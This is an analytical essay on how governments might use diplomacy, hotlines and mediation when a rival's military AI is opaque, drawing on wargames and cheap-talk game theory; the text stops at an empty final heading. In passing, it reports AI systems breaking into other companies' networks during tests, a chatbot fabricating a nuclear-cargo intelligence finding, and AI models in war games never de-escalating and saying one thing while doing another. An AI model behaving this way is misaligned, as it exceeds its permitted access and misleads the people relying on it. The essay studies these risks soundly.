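# Diplomacy, crisis communication and mediation when a rival's military AI is opaque

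## Why a rival's military AI is hard to judge

Military AI is artificial intelligence in a state's weapons, intelligence work or command systems. Much of it is opaque to other governments, which cannot observe what a rival's systems can do, what part they play in decisions, or how reliable they are. To reduce this uncertainty, governments can talk to each other directly or through go-betweens, keep lines open for use in a crisis, or accept help from a third party. These tools are much older than AI, and most of the experience with them comes from the Cold War. Whether they suit AI is unsettled. It is easy to confuse the question of whether uncertain governments want to talk at all with the question of whether talking reduces their uncertainty.

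### Present military uses

*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) compares AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology that other capabilities draw on. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists uses of AI including intelligence analysis, target recommendation, autonomous manoeuvre and routine office work.

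The most visible examples come from the United States. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note saying that one of them was a school. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and about half a million "power users" by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). In an internal memo, the Pentagon pushed ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). China is testing AI to help its missiles dodge defences, according to a New York Times review of more than 100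 Chinese studies (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*).

### Four unknowns

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems, the satellites and radars that watch for missile launches, already use semi-automated technology, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In a hypothetical case, state A has added some of this AI, and its software watches for launches and also weighs other signs of a coming attack. During a dispute, its rival, B, sends extra reconnaissance flights along A's coast to get a better look, and A's software may classify them as preparation for an attack. B would need to know how the software is likely to classify the flights, but would have trouble finding out.

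B needs to know what the system can do, such as whether it merely counts aircraft or can connect the flights with troop movements and radio traffic. Outsiders can try to count missiles and ships. The Federation of American Scientists puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, and Stanciuc puts the number of launch silos in the country's northern deserts at about 320. Jing'an, a private Chinese company, claimed to have located more than 100 US warships within days from ship and flight data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Software is harder to observe because a building full of servers looks the same from above whichever model runs inside it, and the model can change overnight. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic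 by October*. A careful foreign assessment from that summer could have been out of date within weeks.

It is also hard to judge delegation, meaning how much a state lets an AI system decide or do without a person's approval. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A high threat score might appear on an officer's screen in A's command post, or it might put missile crews on alert before anyone has looked at it, and A's radars would be the same in both cases. The name of a model doesn't help much, since the same model can serve an office and a command post. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, and put it in the portal alongside Grok and Gemini, according to Vincent (2026),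 in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A foreign analyst cannot tell from this whether a military-tuned version of one of these models advises a commander. Uncertainty about delegation can last for decades. In most accounts of Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Horowitz notes that specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

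A system can perform well for years and then fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. One of the greatest risks, according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, is that AI will apply the right rules rigidly in a situation that nobody foresaw. Other states could track China's test launch of a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, but software tests take place indoors. B has no way to learn in advance how A's software would interpret B's flights if they were three times as numerous as anything in its training data, or if they arrived while a storm had knocked out a radar.

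Intention was hard to read long before AI. According to Just Security, President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union would go. Counting the missiles in Cuba could not answer it. AI adds a difficulty because the same software can serve harmless and threatening purposes. A rival may have built its system because it fears a surprise attack, or because it is planning an attack and wants early warning of retaliation. Automation also makes it harder to tell whose intention an act reflects. US and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

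### What the owner does not know

In this example, A withholds information from B, but A would not fully understand its own software either. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, so A's engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones, which Horowitz counts as a source of accidents. Lonergan observes that the engineers who build generative models struggle to reconstruct the reasoning behind a particular output. According to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests.

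A military can be misled by its own AI. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*; the details here come from Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), which relays their reporting. The account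 relies on four sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

If Beijing had telephoned while the aircraft were in the air, American officials who trusted the report would have said in good faith that the ship was carrying nuclear components. A better phone line or a more candid official would not have helped, because people can pass on only what they know. The call might still have helped by making someone in Washington check the report.

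Such checks are less likely once people trust the machine. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people doing a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the same concern about nuclear command, where AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions.

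### Inadvertent escalation

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side reads an act as more hostile than the other side meant it. A and B can escalate this way in a few steps, even if neither government wants a fight and both act defensively throughout. B sends the flights to see more. A's software scores them as preparation for an attack, and A puts its missile crews on alert as a precaution. B's satellites pick up the alert. B's commanders do not know that software set it off, so they take it as a sign that A is about to strike, and they disperse their bombers and send more flights. This gives A's software stronger evidence that B is preparing to attack.

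Hearing that a machine was at fault might not calm B either. Just Security cites research in which national security experts were more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down. The wish to punish a rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine seems to explain much of the difference. If that finding holds outside the study, truthfully blaming an AI system could make B more likely to escalate.

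### Does military AI make crises more dangerous?

Specialists in nuclear strategy disagree about whether AI makes such spirals more likely. They judge this in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, so war starts only if someone deliberately chooses it.

The pessimists worry that AI will leave leaders less time to decide and make nuclear forces more vulnerable. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less", as Stanciuc relays. A leader who fears losing a war at that pace may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or may give local commanders launch authority in advance. Drones and software that merges data from many sensors could also track mobile missile launchers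 almost in real time, and a state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to use them early. A state that trusts its algorithm completely may also lose the human check on false alarms, either because no officer is on duty or because the officer defers to the system. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American attack on its way, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

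The optimists reply that militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control over nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to hand decisions about using them to software they cannot validate. A mobile launcher that has been found may still survive, since it can move while the information travels to the strike force. Faster detection might also give leaders more time to think and to catch a false alarm. Lonergan adds that deterrence tends to fail through misperception, so AI that gives a state a more accurate picture of its rival should make failure less likely, provided the algorithms are reliable. Edward Geist, whose work she cites, is also optimistic, but for the opposite reason: he expects AI to make military deception more effective, which would leave attackers less sure that a disarming strike could succeed.

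Horowitz thinks both camps may be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until experience teaches them what to expect from it. He considers the early, overconfident period the most dangerous. He also expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are sure their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. China may lack that confidence if its researchers' fears reflect official thinking. Horowitz concedes that there is still too little evidence to settle the dispute. The ship episode does not settle it either, because an analyst trusted a chatbot too much but other people caught the error in time.

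The two camps also tend to look at different states. If state A's software works well, A's leaders gain minutes to decide and a more accurate picture of events. State B sees only that A can now act faster, so the software has no steadying effect on B unless A can find some way to convey those benefits.

### Tools for reducing the uncertainty

Diplomacy is the broadest tool. It can be direct, through talks between officials of the two rival governments, or indirect, through unofficial experts, multilateral meetings or other go-betweens. A's officials might explain that an officer must approve every alert, and B's might announce the flights beforehand. B would then have to decide whether to believe a statement that A could make without giving anything up. Governments in this position may not want to talk, and crisis games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research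 institute in Washington, have tested how players respond to an unknown AI capability. The United States and China did agree in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents.

Crisis communication channels serve a narrower purpose. A hotline is a standing, secure link between named offices in two governments for use in a crisis. A's duty officer could use it to ask B about the flights before anyone alerts the missile crews. The same link can carry incident notification, which is a prompt warning, in an agreed form, about an accident or malfunction that could affect or alarm the other side. Both depend on reaching someone who knows what is going on and having time to ask, and 90 seconds is very little time for a call through interpreters.

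In mediation, a third party carries, shapes or adds to what two rivals tell each other. In the lightest form, called good offices, the third party provides a place or a channel for talks and proposes no terms. A mediator with its own radars could do more, such as telling one rival that the other's bombers were still on the ground.

These tools often produce confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a state's conduct easier for a rival to read without limiting its forces. Lonergan applies the term to the US-China agreements of 2026, which contain no means of enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of AI power. A wider list, which Horowitz takes from Marie-France Desjardins, includes information sharing, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations and, at its broadest, limits on readiness and operations. Information that calms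 a rival may also expose a weakness or help the rival improve its own systems, and Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious for that reason. In November 2026, after President Trump ordered the Pentagon's AI office renamed the Super Intelligence Office, experts were urging it to tell the public as much as its predecessor had, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

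## What crisis games show about facing an unknown AI capability

Real crises offer little evidence about how governments react to a rival's AI. The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 was probably the first between nuclear-armed states in which both used AI-augmented weapons, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), a journalist's article. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which people play a state's decision-makers, receive a briefing on an unfolding crisis and choose what to do. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A wargame can also serve as an experiment if the organisers vary one fact at random between groups of players.

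In crisis games in early 2023, the CSIS Futures Lab varied whether players knew how far a rival had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign policy.

### The CSIS games of 2023

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the government of Green State, a treaty ally of a small country, Orange State. Orange has a maritime territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and could each still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. CSIS used fictional countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

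CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Everyone received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same objectives of deterring Purple from acting against Orange and limiting the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The known-AI group (Treatment A) learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The unknown-AI group (Treatment B) knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple had worked it into its decisions. These players were therefore unsure both what the AI could do and how much Purple had delegated to it, and the games cannot separate the two effects.

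The game had three rounds. In the first, Purple and Orange were in a standoff and nobody had opened fire. Each player picked three moves from a menu of 24, with six options each in the diplomatic, informational, military and economic categories, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were.

The second round began with a limited Purple missile attack on an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange shot down half of the missiles, but the other 20 got through and killed as many as 20 Orange personnel, along with four Green military advisers. Players chose a military response from 24 options and decided which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

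In the third round, Purple attacked Green itself with conventional weapons. It hit intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and ports that supported submarines, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. Players again chose a response, and they rated how likely it was to lead to nuclear escalation.

### Interest in diplomacy and the moves players chose

In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the instruments they used or in how escalatory their moves were. Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military moves alone.

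Their discussions differed more. Both groups valued diplomacy, but CSIS noted more diplomatic outreach in the unknown-AI group. These players hoped to reduce the uncertainty with "direct and indirect diplomatic engagements and crisis communication". They wanted Green and Purple to understand each other's AI, which they believed would make the situation more stable. The known-AI players saw the crisis mainly as a contest between human leaders and talked about sending those leaders clear messages through diplomats.

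The moves that players selected fit this picture less well.

| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, gentlest moves (level 1) | 10 choices | 4 choices | No, for escalation level overall |
| Round 1, mid-range moves (level 3) | 14 choices (36%) | 23 choices (60%) | No, for escalation level overall |
| Preferred target after Purple's first strikes | Decision-making and data processing | Weapons | No |
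| Rated risk of nuclear escalation, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Round 3, military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack | Yes |

The known-AI players chose the gentlest moves, mostly diplomacy and intelligence work, more than twice as often as the unknown-AI players, who favoured level 3. CSIS interprets this as probing, in which a state pushes moderately hard to find out what its rival can do and how determined it is. The menu had diplomatic options at every level, so a player could favour diplomacy and still choose a fairly forceful form of it. But the evidence that the unknown-AI group was keener to talk comes from notes on the discussion, and the group's recorded choices were, if anything, less gentle.

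These counts need some caution. The percentages imply about 39 choices per group, which is what thirteen players would make, but 29 players should have made 87 choices in all. Each player's three choices are also not independent of each other, and level 3 is only one of six levels at which a gap could have appeared. CSIS also writes that no player used only one instrument and that "over 60 percent" of each group used several, which is hard to reconcile unless "several" means three.

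### Third parties in the games

Two of CSIS's three mentions of third parties concern the known-AI group. Players in that group disagreed about whether Green should publicly call for de-escalation or warn Purple's elites privately through third parties or influence campaigns. They also weighed private, public and third-party channels for crisis communication. In both cases, the third party would mainly have carried a message.

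CSIS uses the word "mediation" once, after a passage on the unknown-AI group, where it writes that "these groups" wanted to combine third-party mediation with moving ships and aircraft away from Purple, to signal that Green wished to de-escalate. "These groups" could mean the unknown-AI players in the two exercises or all the players. Either way, the known-AI players were also interested in third parties, so the games are not good evidence that an opaque AI capability makes governments keener on mediators.

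### The reconnaissance dilemma

Both groups also wanted to send more aircraft and other sensors to watch Purple. The unknown-AI players wanted to do this partly to find out whether Purple was using AI to interpret Green's movements, because such a system might misread them. But it could misread the reconnaissance too. Some players also worried that Purple might notice the extra collection and feel pressed to deploy forces to avoid looking as if it were falling behind, which would undercut their attempts at de-escalation. They eventually judged the information worth the risk.

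The known-AI players recognised that Purple's automated warning systems might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation, and they expected direct communication to reduce that danger. They also thought Purple's software would weigh probabilities and not conclude too quickly that war was imminent. CSIS adds that wars are rare and extra reconnaissance is common, so a system trained on past patterns should treat the flights as routine.

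That argument depends on the data the system learned from. Suppose that extra flights come before 90% of attacks but also occur in 10% of ordinary weeks. If an attack comes in one week out of 10,000, a week with extra flights has about a 0.09% chance of ending in an attack. But a system trained on simulations in which half the weeks ended in an attack would estimate that chance at 90%, unless somebody had corrected for how rare real attacks are. Green's players could not have known which kind of system Purple had without asking or spying.

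CSIS argues that the games count against the idea that AI sets off a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, because players looked for a way out through diplomacy and intelligence. This seems too generous, since sending more sensors towards an anxious rival is a good example of how a security dilemma starts. The organisers had written Purple's moves in advance, so the games could not show how a Purple government would have reacted to the flights.

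### After the first strikes

When fighting began, the known-AI players considered attacking Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications. The unknown-AI players preferred to destroy weapons because they could not tell how much Purple's decisions depended on AI. Some players warned against cutting Purple's communications, arguing that its software would give it worse advice without fresh information.

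The groups differed most clearly in the third round, by which time all the players believed that Green and Purple were at war. The known-AI group chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way to back down, considering how both Purple's leaders and its algorithms would interpret its actions. The unknown-AI group chose a heavier conventional attack. Its players called this "escalating to de-escalate" and meant it to make up for what they did not know about Purple's AI. CSIS concludes that gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once fighting has begun.

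If CSIS is right, governments have a strong reason to talk about AI before a crisis turns violent, but the statistical support is thin. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, and only the one about military responses in the third round was significant. With six independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

### A scripted rival and a small sample

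Wargame designers call this format "1.5-sided". The Green players made real decisions, while Purple, unknown to them, followed a script that had it escalate step by step whatever Green did. The script gave both groups the same events to respond to, so that CSIS could compare their choices. It also meant that Green's messages could not change Purple's actions. Purple would fire its missiles in the second round even if a player had proposed talks in the first.

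The games therefore recorded whether players wanted to talk but could not test whether talking works. A test would need live players on both sides and a channel that the organisers open in some games and close in others. They could then check whether the channel made Green's estimate of Purple's AI more accurate. The script may also have influenced the third round, because players who had favoured diplomacy had by then seen Purple attack twice.

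With fourteen or fifteen players in each group, the lack of a significant difference in the first round is only weak evidence that the groups chose alike. If 30% of one group and 80% of the other favored an option, a standard test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would often miss smaller ones. The discussion notes are more informative about players' reasons, but they cover only a few conversations, and one persuasive former diplomat could have shifted any of them.

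According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, small runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because resources are limited, and games strongly bias players towards action. That bias could inflate interest in diplomacy as well as in force, since a player with three moves will probably use one to send an envoy, while a real government might wait.

CSIS acknowledges many of these limits. It calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for versions in which the rival has either no AI or better AI than Green. The version without AI would be especially useful because both groups faced a rival with AI, so nobody can tell whether the unknown-AI players were reacting to AI or would have reacted the same way to any secret weapon.

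### Is uncertainty the main danger?

A much larger set of games suggests that false confidence can be worse than uncertainty. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams went through two crises between evenly matched nuclear states. Only the teams' cyber positions varied. Some had weaknesses in the networks that control their nuclear weapons, and some had an exploit, a way to break into the rival's networks.

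Schneider and her co-authors found that uncertainty about weaknesses put no immediate pressure on teams to strike first, although many scholars had expected it to. Teams took the greatest risks when an exploit made them overconfident. They then favoured aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces and put their own nuclear forces on alert. Teams that worried about their weaknesses sometimes gave launch authority to lower commanders or relied on automation. This made an accidental launch more likely, and in a real crisis it would also make the state harder for its rival to understand.

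These games were about hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They also don't fully match the CSIS results, because the CSIS players who knew less attacked harder in the third round. However, Schneider and colleagues looked mainly at nuclear risks, and the unknown-AI players kept their attack conventional. If the finding about overconfidence carries over to AI, a conversation that leaves a government wrongly certain about its rival's systems could do more harm than no conversation.

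### Intentions and technical details

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment from Schneider's group at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which tested how much the technical details of an AI weapon matter. The researchers divided 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional standoff near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, whose commander wanted to switch on a new AI system that linked the ships' defences. The system could either pick targets for a person to approve or fire by itself.

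The organisers told some teams that the system judged threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others that it did so 95–99% of the time. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on what the teams recommended. In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the teams' advice, and it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. The organisers then varied China's response, and this did change the teams' choices. Some teams learned that China was calling for calm and had pulled its boats back. Others learned that President Xi had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe to reunite the motherland, and that China was claiming control of the waters and airspace around Taiwan.

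The AI belonged to the players' own side, so the experiment does not show how people react to a rival's system. It does suggest that experts may give less weight to technical performance than to what the other government wants. If the same is true of a rival's AI, a briefing on the accuracy of Purple's software would have calmed Green less than evidence that Purple did not want a war. That evidence included both a public statement and boats leaving the area, so the effect of the statement alone is unknown.

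### Reactions to a rival's AI

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran one of the larger experiments in which the AI belongs to a foreign opponent. According to the university's Wilder School, where he teaches, he recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia. They all faced a foreign government's interference in an election. One group heard that human hackers were responsible, another that AI was assisting the hackers, and a third that a "strategic" AI program was running the whole operation.

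The people facing the AI-run attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence, regardless of their professional experience. A small minority, who believed that AI would one day replace their profession, reacted recklessly. People in the other groups mostly did what they had trained to do. Whyte's "Bolts from the blue" (also summarised by the VCU Wilder School) found a similar pattern in two simulations with military and policy professionals. People hesitated and wanted more intelligence when an AI had authority to decide, but behaved much as usual when it only assisted.

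As in the CSIS notes, Whyte's participants wanted to know more when they faced an AI they did not understand. But they asked for intelligence, and nothing in the summaries indicates that they wanted to question the opponent. A government that wants information may send a diplomat, a spy or a reconnaissance aircraft, and sending an aircraft raises the same dilemma that Green's players faced.

Just Security relayed a finding that experts forgive human error more readily than machine error. It seems to come from *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (2022), in which Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. In one scenario, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

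Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Distrust of machines could therefore lead to restraint or retaliation, depending on whose machine it was and what it had done. But survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a president who had to order the retaliation might hesitate.

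### Autonomy as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the research institute RAND, describes a game in which both people and machines made decisions in a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Giving a machine more freedom to fire can be a threat, because it suggests that an opponent who comes too close will not get the chance to negotiate.

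But the signal reaches a rival only if the owner announces the change or the machines visibly behave differently, and the rival may not believe an announcement. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, an officer might be reassured to see a warship turn back, but the software tracking it might not register the turn as a sign of de-escalation.

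### Recent games with human and AI players

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* includes a journalist's first-hand account of a version of the Hoover game played in autumn 2025. This time, political staffers and China specialists in Washington played senior Chinese military leaders with a new AI defence system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, and kept to this however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system still malfunctioned and killed American military personnel, and American leaders moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

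The players were Americans imagining how Chinese officers would think, so their caution is weak evidence about Beijing. But even if Chinese leaders were just as careful, nobody on an American ship could see the setting they had chosen. The Americans would know only that a Chinese system had opened fire, and would have to decide whether to believe Beijing's account of what went wrong.

Researchers have also had AI models play the leaders. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models in nuclear crisis games run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London had eight ways to de-escalate, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and used none of them in 21 games. The models readily said one thing and did another. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that such games reveal something about language models but very little about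 nuclear crises under human control.

The Hoover experiment supports that objection. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate the same teams of advisers. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, and their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people better. For now, games between AI models are poor evidence on whether anxious leaders would want to talk, though they would matter more if leaders began taking advice from such models in a crisis.

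A tabletop game run by Hoover and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined the narrower problem of how American drones and unmanned vessels can avoid collisions with Chinese ones. Breaking Defense reports that the expert players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these machines even if China rejects the rules, or accepts and then breaks them. They thought this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms. American drones could start following such rules before any talks with Beijing, and Chinese crews could watch how they behaved.

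## When a statement about military AI can be believed

Suppose A's foreign minister assures B that an officer must approve every alert that A's warning software recommends. A government that followed this rule would say so, but one that had handed launch decisions to software might say the same to keep B calm. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false.

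### The case against words

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is wasteful, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both states would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. At least one of them must be wrong, and they could find out which by comparing what they know. Fearon concludes that ignorance alone cannot explain a war, because something must also stop the two governments from sharing their information.

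His explanation rests on three premises. First, leaders know things about their forces, plans and willingness to fight that a rival cannot see. Second, they can gain by misrepresenting these things. They may exaggerate their strength to win concessions, hide it to preserve surprise, or play down their readiness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Third, leaders give up nothing by making a plain announcement.

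In Fearon's model, a challenger decides how much territory to seize from a defender, who can first announce what it would fight for. If the challenger seized less whenever the defender sounded firm, every defender would sound firm, including those who meant to give way. The challenger would learn nothing from the announcement and have no reason to change its plans, so the announcement does not change the risk of war.

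He finds the same pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This was true, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning made little difference in Berlin. Germany's chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sharper warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for everyone.

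Military AI fits these premises, with some complications. A government may not know how its own software would behave in a crisis, in which case it has no private information about that to reveal or hide. It is also harder to guess which way a government would lie. A would understate how much it has delegated to AI if it wanted to reassure B, but might overstate it to deter B, as some of RAND's players did when they used autonomy to show resolve. B has to work out whether A wants to reassure or deter it before it can decide how to discount A's words.

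Even if A described its approval rule truthfully, the rule might be gone within days, after a software update or a change of minister. Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which two states understand each other perfectly but one cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger.

### Where talk can inform

Fearon's challenger and defender want opposite things, but much of the danger from military AI arises where rivals share an interest in avoiding war. Neither A nor B wants to fight over a misread reconnaissance flight. According to *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything and be believed, while talk between complete opponents is "babbling". Fearon thinks two states should find it easy to avoid a conflict by talking if each would attack only because it expected the other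 to.

Most rivals fall somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in this position can be believed, but only in vague terms. Suppose that A's software has a sensitivity between 0, where it ignores nearby aircraft, and 1, where it treats any aircraft as an attacker. B considers every value equally likely and wants to keep its flights at a distance that matches the true value. A wants them 0.1 farther away because it also dislikes being watched. If B believed exact figures, A would add 0.1 to the truth, so B cannot rely on them.

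A can still use two words honestly. It can call the sensitivity "low" if the value is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. B then keeps a distance of 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a sensitivity of exactly 0.3, A would like a distance of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that point A prefers the shorter distance and above it the longer one, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. If A wanted only 0.05 of extra distance, it could use three words, and if it wanted 0.25 or more, B could not believe any of them. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the distance it wants and the one it gets.)

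A message such as "keep well clear of this coast during our exercise" might therefore be believable when a precise threshold would not be. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that long conversations can also achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has anything to reveal. This is a modest argument for standing dialogues over one-off declarations. But these results show only that informative talk is possible, since in all such models the two sides can also keep ignoring each other, and neither gains by being the first to listen.

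The minister's assurance that a human decides is harder to assess than a warning to keep clear. A government planning a surprise attack wants B to relax just as much as a peaceful one does, so both have a reason to give that assurance.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A lets AI launch strikes without a person's approval. Among 100 states that looked just like A, B would then expect 30 to delegate launch decisions and 70 not to. Suppose also that all 70 restrained states say that a human decides, and so do 27 of the 30 delegating states. Then 27 of the 97 states that say so are lying, and A's saying so lowers B's estimate from 0.30 to 27/97, or about 0.28.

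B then proposes an inspection that would reveal a good deal about how A's command system works. Suppose 80% of restrained states would accept, since they have less to hide, but only 20% of delegating states would. Out of 70 restrained states and 30 delegating ones, 56 and 6 would accept. If A accepts, B's estimate that A delegates therefore falls from 0.30 to 6/62, or about 0.10.

| What A does | Restrained states that would do this | Delegating states that would do this | B's estimate that A delegates (initially 0.30) |
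|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a human decides | 100% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Admits that AI can launch strikes | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Accepts the inspection | 80% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Refuses the inspection | 20% | 80% | 0.63 |

The calculation applies Bayes' rule, and the result depends on how differently the two kinds of state behave. Nearly all states of both kinds make the statement, so B learns little from it about which kind A is. The two kinds respond differently to an offer of inspection, so B learns something from A's answer even before an inspection takes place. If B heard the statement and then saw A accept, and if the two choices were otherwise unrelated, B's estimate would fall to about 0.09, almost the same as if A had accepted without making the statement.

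A small change can still matter. If B meant to disperse its bombers at any estimate above 0.29, the minister's sentence alone would keep them on the ground. Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about a much larger fear, that the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Rivals who are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether Washington would abuse it, need only enough reassurance to keep them from starting a preventive war. Patell and Guest count private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they think officials who stress the same aims year after year give some evidence of their real aims.

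### Signals that cost something

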